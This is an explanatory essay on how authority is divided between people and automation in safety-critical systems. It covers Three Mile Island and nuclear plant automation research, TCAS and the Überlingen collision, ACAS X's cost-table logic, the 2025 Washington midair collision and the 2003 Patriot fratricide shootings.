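A high water level in the pressuriser normally means the reactor has plenty of water. This is not true when the leak is at the top of the pressuriser, because water moves towards the opening and steam forming in the reactor pushes more water after it. The gauge then reads high while the core is losing water. The crew at Three Mile Island had no instrument that measured the water level in the core.

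The operators overrode the pumps because they believed what two instruments, the light and the level gauge, appeared to show, so they were not simply trusting themselves over a machine. The two readings also fitted together, because if the valve was shut, there was no obvious leak, and a rising level could only mean too much water.

Other readings contradicted this. The crew should have recognised that the system was losing water, because pressure kept falling while the temperature stayed constant. Eleven minutes in, an alarm signalled that water was collecting at the bottom of the containment building. The pipe below the relief valve was also hot, and under one emergency procedure a temperature of 200°F there indicated that the valve was open. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered readings of just over 200°F in ordinary operation.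 He recalled about 230°F during the accident and attributed it to heat left from the valve's first opening. The recorded temperature reached 285°F.

The control room made it harder to put these clues together. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. The other operator, Craig Faust, later said, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind.

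Frederick's first decision was an understandable mistake, given the light, the gauge and his training. Keeping the flow low for so long as the contrary evidence built up is harder to defend. The risks were also very unequal, since an overfilled system might have damaged pipes and pumps, while an empty one would destroy the core. But the managers and engineers who arrived during the morning were also slow to understand what was happening, so the problem was not limited to two operators.

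The best evidence for this comes from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which, like Three Mile Island, had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. In September 1977 a relief valve there stuck open, the pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency injection. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and the crew closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, so it did no serious harm. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power might well uncover the core. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, and an engineer at another utility raised similar concerns. According to the President's Commission, nobody passed these warnings on to the plants' operators before the accident.

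Three Mile Island became Perrow's model of a normal accident, but the industry had already seen a similar event at Davis-Besse. An organisation preoccupied with failure, in Weick's sense, would have treated that event as a warning to every similar plant.

### How plants divide the decisions now

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a presentation on their simulator research, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) distinguish five kinds of automatic device in modern plants.

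| Device | What it does |
|---|---|
| Controller | Regulates a quantity such as power, temperature or pressure |
| Program | Switches a group of components on or off in a fixed order |
| Interlock | Blocks an action that would be unsafe in the current situation |
| Limitation | Keeps ordinary operating values within set bounds |
| Protection | Keeps safety-critical values within set bounds |

Emergency shutdown and emergency cooling are protection functions. They follow fixed rules, such as starting the injection pumps when the pressure falls below a set value. A typical protection system measures the pressure through four separate channels and acts if any two of them detect a problem. Suppose that each channel misses a real emergency 1% of the time, independently of the others. The system fails only if at least three channels miss it:

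4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004, or about four in a million.

If each channel also gives a false signal 1% of the time, the chance that at least two do so at once is about six in 10,000, so the arrangement reduces needless shutdowns as well. Real systems do less well because channels that share a design flaw can fail together.

Designers also give operators time to think. Germany, Sweden and the UK expect automatic systems to handle roughly the first 30 minutes of the accidents a plant is designed for, without relying on operators. The US sets no single period, but its reviewers check that operators have enough time for each manual action the safety analysis depends on. The AP1000, an American reactor design now running in Georgia and China, can cool its core for 72 hours with no operator action, using gravity and natural circulation.

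Operators don't need to act during such a grace period, but they still can. Frederick cut the flow less than five minutes into the accident. The NRC therefore also required plants to show operators the actual position of relief valves and how far the reactor water was from boiling. Under the new procedures, operators may reduce emergency injection only when that margin and other readings show that the core has enough cooling. At Three Mile Island the margin disappeared about a minute after Frederick's cut, so such a rule would have required him to restore the flow.

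Older emergency procedures required the crew to diagnose the accident first and then follow the instructions for it, which worked badly when the diagnosis was wrong. The symptom-based procedures that replaced them start from the condition of the plant: whether the chain reaction has stopped, whether the core has enough water, and whether heat is being removed. A crew can then protect the core before knowing which valve has failed.

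The Three Mile Island crew said that they had never experienced that combination of events, at the plant or in a simulator. US operators now train and take examinations on simulators that reproduce their own control room. The crew had also not been told about a similar incident at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977. To prevent another such failure, the US industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979 to study incidents and send the lessons to every plant. The World Association of Nuclear Operators began similar work internationally in 1989, after Chernobyl. The industry made so many changes within a few years that nobody can tell from its later safety record which of them helped most.

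### Does more automation make failures worse?

If Bainbridge is right, this solution carries a danger, because operators who leave more to machines may cope worse when the machines fail. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues looked for this effect in 2014 by combining the results of 18 experiments. According to Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, each experiment compared different degrees of automation, meaning how many stages of a task the machine took over and how much authority it had at each. Each also measured how people performed while the automation worked, and either how they performed when it failed or how well they understood the situation beforehand.

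In an analysis of experiments, people with more automation performed better in routine conditions and had less work. They also understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. For example, a surgeon with a highly automated navigation aid should work faster and more accurately while the aid is right, but get into worse trouble when it is wrong. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that few of the experiments involved working professionals in realistic settings.

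Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of the Norwegian energy research institute IFE looked for the effect in nuclear simulators. IFE's *Control Room and Interaction Design* describes the institute's Halden laboratory, which has three whole-plant simulators. Specialists in plant operation run the scenarios and rate the crews' task performance, awareness, workload and teamwork.

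In an exploratory study from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power, and the crews stepped in when something failed. They had never worked with automation that ran a whole plant. An expert observer pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to have lost track of what was happening, and the researchers compared these records with performance scores, video and interviews. They found 17 probable cases of operators being out of the loop. After experts examined each case, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred. The study supports this conclusion only weakly, because it was designed to vary other things, such as displays and staffing, and did not compare automation with manual operation.

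They also reanalysed two experiments in which a computer guided operators through written procedures or carried out some of the steps. In the first, at the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no measurable effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. However, most of the participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone.

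The second experiment, at Halden, used licensed crews and is the more informative of the two. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports its results in full. The crews tested a plant's pressure relief system with four versions of the procedures, one manual and three with increasing automation. They had to deal with a valve that failed to close, as had happened at Three Mile Island.

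| Measure as automation increased | The 18 experiments | The Halden experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | Better | Not measured |
| Workload | Lower | No clear effect |
| Performance after a failure | Worse | No clear effect |
| Awareness of the situation | Worse | Better |

Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the model.

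Their best objection is that in the Halden experiment the valve failed, while the computerised procedures kept working. The lumberjack effect is about failures of the automation itself, such as recommending a wrong step or not reporting that a valve is open. A working assistant might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and a better assistant might help more. Both sets of results could therefore be right.

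The two groups also measured awareness differently. The Halden researchers asked operators how important particular plant readings were at that moment. Wickens and colleagues would have asked for the current values, because an operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The finding was also statistically borderline (*p* = 0.05). In their own ratings, the crews reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased, as the lumberjack model predicts.

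The experiment was also small, with eight crews in each condition. If more automation tripled the number of crews that missed a fault, from one in eight to three in eight, the difference could easily be chance. Larger experiments are hard to arrange, and the NRC describes systematic research with real operators in full scenarios as challenging. Its own test facility often uses students on simplified tasks. According to *Novices as models of expert operators*, this can create mental demands similar to those that experts face, so students can help identify workload problems. They may still respond to a failure differently from a trained crew.

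Jamieson and Skraaning are right that a designer cannot assume the laboratory effect will be as large in a control room. A licensed crew has procedures, several people and years of practice, any of which might reduce it. But Jamieson and Skraaning's results don't show that a crew would cope well if the automation gave wrong instructions. The 18 experiments are still the better guide to that situation, even though their tasks were less realistic.

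### Showing what the automation is doing

If operators lose track of automation, one remedy is a display that shows what it is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested such displays in three experiments with licensed crews in full-scale simulators. In the first two, crews performed better with displays that showed the activity of individual devices of the five kinds listed above. In the third, automation carried out whole procedures and separate displays showed what it was doing, but the researchers did not find the same benefits.

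One possible reason is that the state of a single device is easy to display. An operator who sees that an interlock is holding a valve shut knows at once why the valve won't open. When a system works through a whole procedure, the operator has to follow its plan, the reason for each step and its estimate of the plant's state, which may be wrong, while also watching the plant. The experiments did not establish whether this was the reason.

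The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island correctly showed what the control system had done, but the operators needed to know what had happened to the valve. Skraaning and Jamieson's definition of transparency accordingly includes the effects of automation as well as its activities.

The word "transparency" can mislead designers because engineers use it in two opposite senses, as Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*. In human factors research it means that operators can see into the automation, while in fields such as computer networking it means that the technology works so smoothly that users don't notice it. Skraaning and colleagues read the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as a failure of transparency in the second sense, which the developers had chosen deliberately. They also reviewed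 tests, mostly on military tasks, of a leading model for making computer agents transparent, and found the evidence for its predicted benefits unconvincing.

### AI in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have so far tried AI mainly in work that supports the reactor's operation. Operation and maintenance account for about two-thirds of the operating costs of existing plants, according to *Socio‐Technical Risk‐Informed AI‐Driven Automation Trustworthiness Evaluation (ST‐RATE)*, so utilities have a strong reason to automate this work. The article describes machine-learning tools that predict when equipment will wear out, language models that explain a diagnosed fault, and monitoring systems meant to help operators understand the state of the plant. Much of this is still being researched or demonstrated, but document search has come into practical use sooner. In 2025, the Diablo Canyon plant in California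 was introducing a generative AI tool to help staff search its very large archive of technical records.

Systems that advise operators come closer to making safety decisions. Idaho National Laboratory has developed several versions of a computerised support system that monitors the plant, diagnoses faults and recommends a response. It does not take any action itself, as Skraaning and colleagues note. This is about level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Developers of advanced reactors are also working on AI that would go much further and manage some abnormal conditions by itself.

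Researchers have also used AI to analyse human error. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play the crew at Three Mile Island and reported that the agents took 134.8 minutes to reach the correct decision, against 138 minutes in reality. This match is weak evidence that the simulation is realistic, because a hidden moderator corrected the agents when they recovered implausibly early compared with the historical record. The simulation also cast George Kunder as the most junior operator, although he was the unit's superintendent of technical support and reached the control room about 45 minutes after the accident began. A plant could not safely base staffing or training decisions on such a simulation.

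The main regulators do not ban AI, but they have not lowered their standards for it. In the US, an AI component in a protection system would have to meet the same reliability, independence and testing requirements as other digital safety equipment. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets fewer detailed rules and expects the plant's operator to show that a system is safe. In 2024 the two regulators and their Canadian counterpart published joint guidance that asked developers to consider how much an AI system does without a person and how serious its failure would be. On both counts, a document search tool that a trained engineer checks is fairly easy to justify, while a learning system that controls emergency cooling is very hard.

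It is hard to show that a learning system is safe enough for such a role. Skraaning and colleagues set two conditions for highly automated plants. Operators must be able to understand and predict what the automation does, and after a failure, investigators must be able to determine how and why it happened. Unlike a fixed pressure limit, which easily meets both conditions, a large neural network may meet neither. In *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) name scarce good data and opaque algorithms among the main obstacles in research on reducing human error. Severe reactor accidents are so rare that a model would have to learn about them mostly from simulations, which may omit the interaction that causes the next accident.

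Learning systems are also less useful here than in maintenance. Starting a pump when the pressure falls below a limit takes no subtle judgement, and existing equipment does it in a fraction of a second. A plant that replaced its four pressure channels with four copies of one trained model would lose much of the benefit of having four, because the copies would tend to make the same mistakes.

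## Collision avoidance in the air since the Überlingen crash

Airline pilots must now obey a collision-avoidance computer even when an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite. Aviation adopted this rule after two aircraft collided over the German town of Überlingen in 2002. It goes further than the procedures introduced after the Three Mile Island accident, which limited when operators could cut back an automatic cooling system.

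The computer is part of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). US rules have required TCAS on airliners with more than 30 seats since the end of 1993, and European rules since 2000. Controllers normally keep aircraft apart, and TCAS is a last defence for the rare occasions when controllers fail to do so.

### How TCAS works

Every airliner carries a transponder, a radio that replies to queries with the aircraft's altitude. TCAS, which needs no equipment on the ground, queries the transponders of nearby aircraft. It uses the time each reply takes to arrive to calculate that aircraft's distance, and finds its direction with a directional antenna.

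The German accident investigators' report on Überlingen, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), explains how the computer decides when to act. Every second it recalculates the time to closest approach, which is the distance between the aircraft divided by the speed at which they are closing. At 21:34:56 UTC on the night of the accident, the two aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 718 knots (nautical miles per hour):

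7.11 ÷ 718 × 3,600 ≈ 35.6 seconds.

They collided 36 seconds later.

At cruising altitude, TCAS gives a traffic alert when the time to closest approach falls below 48 seconds. The crew hears "traffic, traffic" and looks for the other aircraft, but must not manoeuvre on the alert alone. If the time falls below 35 seconds and the aircraft are still going to pass too close vertically, TCAS gives a resolution advisory, which in practice is an order to climb or descend, never to turn. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate by radio, so that one crew hears "climb, climb" and the other "descend, descend".

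The pilot switches off the autopilot, begins the manoeuvre within five seconds, and climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration, the orders are meant to keep the aircraft at least 300 to 700 feet apart vertically.

### The control room in Zurich

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people aboard. A Boeing 757 cargo plane was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with a crew of two. Their routes crossed in a part of German airspace that Swiss controllers in Zurich managed.

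Two controllers were on duty in Zurich. One went to rest at about 21:15, as night-shift controllers had done for years with their managers' knowledge. The other now had to plan the traffic, control it by radar and guide approaches to Friedrichshafen airport. He worked at two screens with two radio frequencies, and had to move between workstations to talk on each frequency.

Technicians were changing the radar system that night. Their work disabled a visual warning that, by the BFU's estimate, would have alerted the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. It also cut the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres, and the backup telephone system had a fault. A memo listed the affected systems and said the radar would run in a fallback mode, but did not explain that the visual warning would be missing.

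The Tupolev's crew first called Zurich at 21:30:11 and reported being at 36,000 feet. The Boeing had reached the same height 21 seconds earlier. The two aircraft were still about 64 nautical miles apart, and the controller did not notice that their paths would cross. He was busy trying to telephone Friedrichshafen airport about a delayed Airbus that was approaching it.

Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the conflict when their warning went off at 21:33:24, and they tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. They couldn't reach the Zurich controller, and the rules did not allow them to instruct the aircraft without consulting him. He had until 21:33:49 to tell the Tupolev to descend if the aircraft were to keep the required separation, but he gave the instruction a minute too late.

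The controller had lost several backups at once. Maintenance work had disabled both the visual warning and the telephone lines, and the colleague who might have spotted the conflict was away under the rest arrangement. The Swiss company had already had a warning about this arrangement in May 2001, when the same controller let two aircraft come too close while working alone. The company responded by adding a distance scale to the radar screens, but in July 2002 the fallback mode disabled that too.

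### The last fifty seconds

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic alert | Traffic alert | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders a climb as the pilot starts to descend | TCAS orders a descent, and the captain complies | Finishes the instruction |
| 21:34:59 | Copilot points out the climb order; captain answers that the controller is guiding them down | | |
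| 21:35:03 | Captain acknowledges the instruction | | Repeats the instruction |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS orders a faster descent | |
| 21:35:13 | Captain looks for the Boeing on the wrong side | | Says the other aircraft is to the right, when it is to the left |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" | Does not hear the report |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders a faster climb; the descent continues | | |
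| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that both aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first orders accurately. The Tupolev could probably even have stayed level, since the Boeing, descending at 1,500 feet per minute for 30 seconds, would have passed 750 feet below it. The danger came from the Tupolev also descending.

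The BFU thought the Tupolev's crew would probably have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. When the TCAS order came, seven seconds after he began his instruction, the crew had already accepted that instruction as the solution to a conflict they had been watching on their display. The captain may also not have known that TCAS was giving the other crew the opposite order.

The crew's documents did not settle whether to follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. The Tupolev's flight manual described visual lookout and obedience to controllers as the most important means of avoiding a collision, but it also prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS order. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which could mean that the controller came first. The pilots had passed a TCAS course, but they had never practised with the system in a simulator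 and, according to their airline, had never received a TCAS order in flight.

The copilot, who twice drew attention to the order, had no official role on this flight and sat behind the other pilots. The carrier deck's rule that anyone may call a halt would not have been enough here, because an aircraft cannot stop in flight while its crew discusses a disagreement. The crew needed a rule, set in advance, for which instruction to follow.

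The controller could not have settled the disagreement either. TCAS did not automatically send its orders to the ground, and his radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, so the earliest he could have seen the Boeing descending was 21:35:24. By then he had turned to the Airbus on the other screen. The Boeing's crew had reported their descent as soon as the radio channel was free.

TCAS itself had a weakness in its reversal logic. The version on both aircraft could reverse its instructions during a manoeuvre, but only after the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended at almost the same rate with less than 100 feet between them, so TCAS did not reverse its instructions. Engineers had developed a change to this logic before the accident. EUROCONTROL found that the changed logic would have reversed the instructions and kept the aircraft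 safely apart, provided the Boeing's crew followed them.

### An earlier warning in Japan

The same conflict had arisen in Japan 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller confused two Japan Airlines flights and told the wrong crew to descend. That crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, and the other crew received one to descend. The first captain followed the controller and the other crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. It was daylight, and the first captain saw the other aircraft in time to dive beneath it. The aircraft missed each other by little more than 100 metres, and the dive injured about 100 people.

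The near miss showed that correct TCAS orders and a controller's mistake could together put a crew in more danger. The rules in force in July 2002 still did not deal clearly with that combination. Procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets worldwide standards, let pilots use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. A warning against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS order appeared in a document devoted mainly to technical specifications. As with the Davis-Besse incident before Three Mile Island, the industry had a close precedent but had not turned it into instructions that every crew knew.

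### Why the machine's order prevails

After Überlingen, ICAO made it explicit that a pilot must follow a TCAS order at once, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the order. IATA, the airlines' trade association, also tells them to notify the controller immediately if an order requires them to depart from an instruction, and to return to their assigned level when the conflict is over. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path in the meantime.

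This transfers a lot of authority, but only for a very small task. TCAS determines only whether an aircraft should climb or descend, and at what rate, for less than a minute. It needs no information about why the aircraft came close or where they should go afterwards. Controllers and pilots still settle those questions.

TCAS has better information for this task than the controller or the pilots. Its measurements are fresher than the controller's radar picture, and it receives the instruction issued by the other aircraft's computer. The BFU found that neither crew at Überlingen could have reliably judged the other aircraft's height or path by sight at night. It concluded that a pilot who must choose has no better basis than TCAS.

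Another reason is that the benefit depends on coordination. Even a brilliant pilot who chooses to descend may hit an aircraft whose crew has obeyed an order to descend. The rule therefore has to bind everyone, like a rule about which side of the road to drive on.

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that TCAS has been shown to reduce the risk of mid-air collision substantially. TCAS can still be wrong, for example if another aircraft's transponder reports a false altitude. An airliner normally has only one TCAS unit, and the equipment rules at the time of Überlingen allowed it to fly for up to ten days with that unit broken. These weaknesses justify improving the sensors and the backup, but not letting a crew choose between TCAS and the controller in the last half-minute before a possible collision.

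### How often pilots comply

Pilots follow the orders much less reliably than the rule requires. *TCAS Needs Your Help!* (2020), published by the international federations of airline pilots and air traffic controllers (IFALPA and IFATCA), reports EUROCONTROL's analysis of a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. Pilots followed only 38% of orders correctly, and in 34% of cases manoeuvred in the opposite direction. More had complied by 12 seconds after the order, but almost a third of the responses were still incorrect, and the share of excessive manoeuvres had doubled.

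These figures matter because a wrong-way response is worse than none. Suppose that two crews receive coordinated orders and respond independently at the European rates. The chance that one follows its order while the other does the opposite is

2 × 0.38 × 0.34 ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

The same combination occurred at Überlingen, but the actual risk is much lower than 26%. TCAS gives many orders to aircraft that would have missed each other anyway, and crews may respond differently when a collision is imminent. The radar figures also include mild orders, which only require a pilot to climb or descend more slowly.

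*TCAS II version 7.1* reports that many pilots who heard "adjust vertical speed, adjust" climbed or descended faster, when they were supposed to do so more slowly. Some pilots who seemed to disobey TCAS had therefore been misled by its wording. Engineers replaced the phrase with "level off, level off" in a new version of TCAS, which standards bodies approved in 2008. That version also improved the reversal logic that had failed to help at Überlingen.

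Nobody knows how much the other possible causes contribute. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* notes that the European study did not examine why pilots did not follow TCAS orders. Pilots may be surprised, or see the other aircraft and judge that there is no danger. The study also found about 50 aircraft a day flying with TCAS set to give alerts but no orders, for longer than the equipment rules allow.

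More simulator training should help, but TCAS orders are rare and the response has to be quick. Airbus therefore developed a mode in which the autopilot flies the ordered manoeuvre, and introduced it on the A380 in 2009. The autopilot starts promptly and in the right direction, and does not climb or descend more sharply than necessary. The crew can disconnect it. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, this moves TCAS from about level 4 to about level 6.

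Having the autopilot fly the manoeuvre takes away little of the pilot's choice, because the rule had already removed most of it. But pilots get less practice at flying the manoeuvre by hand, which they still need to do if the autopilot is off.

### ACAS X: from hand-written rules to a table of costs

Engineers built the TCAS logic over decades from many hand-written rules. Holland and colleagues describe it as difficult to modify and poorly suited to new kinds of sensor. The successor to TCAS, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), uses a calculation to determine its instructions to pilots. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues developed this approach for the FAA at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory (*Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, 2010).

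The designers treat an encounter as a series of decisions, one each second. They describe it with three things:

- A *state* contains the difference in height between the aircraft, how fast each is climbing or descending, the time until they come close horizontally, and the order currently in force.
- An *action* is an order such as "climb", or no order at all.
- A *cost* is a number that the designers attach to an undesirable event. A near collision has a very high cost. Each order has a small one, so that the system does not disturb crews without good reason.

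A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach, a method called dynamic programming. For every state one second before that moment, it finds the action with the lowest expected cost. It does the same for two seconds before, using the results it has just calculated, and continues back through the encounter. In symbols:

*J*ₖ(*s*) = min over *a* of [ *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *J*ₖ₋₁(*s′*) ].

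Here *J*ₖ(*s*) is the lowest expected cost from state *s* with *k* seconds left, and *C*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate cost of action *a*. *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the action leads to state *s′* a second later, and the sum covers every possible next state.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the system sometimes waits. Let a collision cost 10,000 and a new order cost 1. With two decisions left, the encounter is equally likely to become harmless or dangerous in the next second. In the harmless state, giving no order leaves a collision risk of 1 in 50,000, at an expected cost of 0.2. In the dangerous state, no order means a risk of 1 in 2,000 and a cost of 5. An order there reduces the risk to 1 in 50,000, for a total cost of 1.2. The computer would choose that order, so the expected cost of waiting now is

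0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.7.

An immediate order would reduce the risk to one in a million, but its total penalty of 1.01 is higher than the penalty for waiting. If the chance of the dangerous state were 90%, the penalty for waiting would be 1.10 and the system would give the order now.

The computer does all this before any flight and stores the costs in a large table. In the air, the system's sensors are imperfect, so it estimates how likely each state is, looks up the corresponding costs and chooses the action with the lowest average cost. The table does not change in flight, so ACAS X does not learn from its encounters.

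Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos note in *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems* that the method is hard to extend to more variables. If each variable can take 30 values, five variables give about 24 million states, and seven give about 22 billion. The results also depend on the accuracy of the probabilities. Early versions assumed that pilots always obeyed. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer report in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that safety can suffer when pilots do not. They therefore extended the method to include uncertain responses, which seems justified given the European compliance figures.

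The table is too large to check by reading, so engineers tested it on millions of simulated encounters, generated from statistical models of recorded air traffic, and compared the results with those of TCAS. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory also checked it mathematically. They modelled how aircraft move and how quickly a pilot responds, and proved in which positions each order would be safe. They found states in which a development version of the table gave an order that conflicted with the proof.

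Simulation estimates how often the system fails in traffic similar to recorded traffic. The proof complements this by covering every position, but it holds only if the aircraft and pilots behave as assumed. Standards bodies approved the airliner version of the system in 2018.

### The Washington collision

TCAS is designed not to issue avoidance instructions close to the ground. On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. The collision happened half a mile from the airport, according to testimony by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026). All 67 people aboard both aircraft died.

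The collision happened at about 300 feet. The TCAS version that the BFU described gives a descending aircraft no orders below 900 feet and no spoken alerts below 400 feet. Designers chose such limits because an order to descend could send a landing aircraft into the ground, and because aircraft near an airport often pass close together without danger. The jet's crew heard a traffic alert about 20 seconds before the collision, but traffic alerts don't include instructions on which way to go.

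The crews therefore had no TCAS orders in some of the busiest airspace they used, and their safety depended mainly on the route design, the controller and their own eyes. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* lists the limitations of both aircraft's collision-avoidance systems among the contributing factors. A blocked radio transmission may have caused the helicopter's crew to miss part of an instruction to pass behind the jet. They were also flying above the maximum altitude for their route. FLYING's *NTSB Cites Multiple Factors Behind Washington Midair Collision* (2026) adds the controllers' workload and errors in Black Hawk altimeters.

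The NTSB mainly blamed organisations, several of which had failed to act on known risks. The FAA had placed a helicopter route very close to a runway's approach path without adequate procedures to keep the traffic apart. Even a helicopter flying at the route's 200-foot limit could pass only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft. In the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said that the conditions for the accident had existed long before that night.

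TCAS had recorded some of the evidence that the route was unsafe. In March 2025 the NTSB reported that helicopters near the airport had triggered at least one TCAS order to an airliner every month from 2011 to 2024. The orders protected individual aircraft at greater heights, but an organisation preoccupied with failure would have examined them together and moved the route.

According to FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, the first of the NTSB's 50 recommendations concerns ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions. The board wants aircraft to carry receivers as well as transmitters, so that crews can see surrounding traffic on a display. This would help near the ground, where TCAS does not issue orders, but only if the other aircraft is broadcasting. The pilots would still have to decide how to avoid it.

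## Patriot and Aegis air defence

Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air-defence system, and Aegis, which defends US Navy cruisers and destroyers, can both identify a target and fire at it automatically. Both have shot down aircraft that posed no threat. An air-defence computer first has to work out what an approaching object is, whereas TCAS deals with aircraft that report their own height. A mistake in air defence can destroy a friendly aircraft or an airliner, while an unnecessary TCAS order to climb or descend usually does little harm.

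### From radar echo to missile launch

The computer links successive radar echoes into a track, which records where an object is and how it is moving. It classifies the track partly by this movement, since a ballistic missile usually travels faster and descends more steeply than an aircraft. To identify friendly aircraft, the system sends a coded radio query called identification friend or foe (IFF), which they answer automatically. An answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a friendly aircraft may fail to answer because its transponder is broken. Other units can also share information over data links. Patriot's operators see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

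The crew can then hand over more or less of the decision to fire.

| Setting | What the computer does | What the crew must do before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Helps prepare the engagement | Authorise it |
| Patriot, automatic | Fires at targets that fit its rules | Nothing, but can stop it |
| Aegis, manual | Displays tracks | Direct the engagement |
| Aegis, Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the firing solution | Make the final decision |
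| Aegis, Auto SM | Prepares more of the engagement | Take a deliberate action to fire |
| Aegis, Auto-Special | Fires at threats that fit its rules | Nothing, but can stop it |

Patriot's automatic mode and Aegis's Auto-Special are at about level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Crews of both systems can also destroy a missile in flight.

Aegis offers more choice than the table shows. In *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, Scharre (2018) explains that each ship has its own rules, which the Navy calls doctrine. A captain can require a person to approve shots at aircraft while letting the computer fire at cruise missiles, which give less warning. Patriot crews in 2003 had only a few modes, with rules that engineers had written years earlier.

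### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, but they had no role against aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and that none of the nine caused damage or deaths.

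Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot unit's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed, and killed both airmen. According to Scharre, a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision.

The crew had little to check the computer against. The Tornado's IFF had failed, and a British minister's report quoted by The Register (2004) also said the inexperienced crew lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the jet. The Defense Science Board found that the links between Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships were so weak that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". In some cases even its connection to battalion headquarters was poor.

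After this shooting, commanders wanted an extra check before any launch. They left the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes how this safeguard failed.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or forgot under pressure, and the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its seeker, which found no ballistic missile but detected a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor hit the jet and killed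 its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Better IFF might have saved the Tornado. It would probably not have prevented the second launch, because the computer was tracking a target that did not exist. While the launchers were on standby, a person had to act before any missile could launch, but that action was also a normal step in preparing to fight, so the director could launch one unintentionally.

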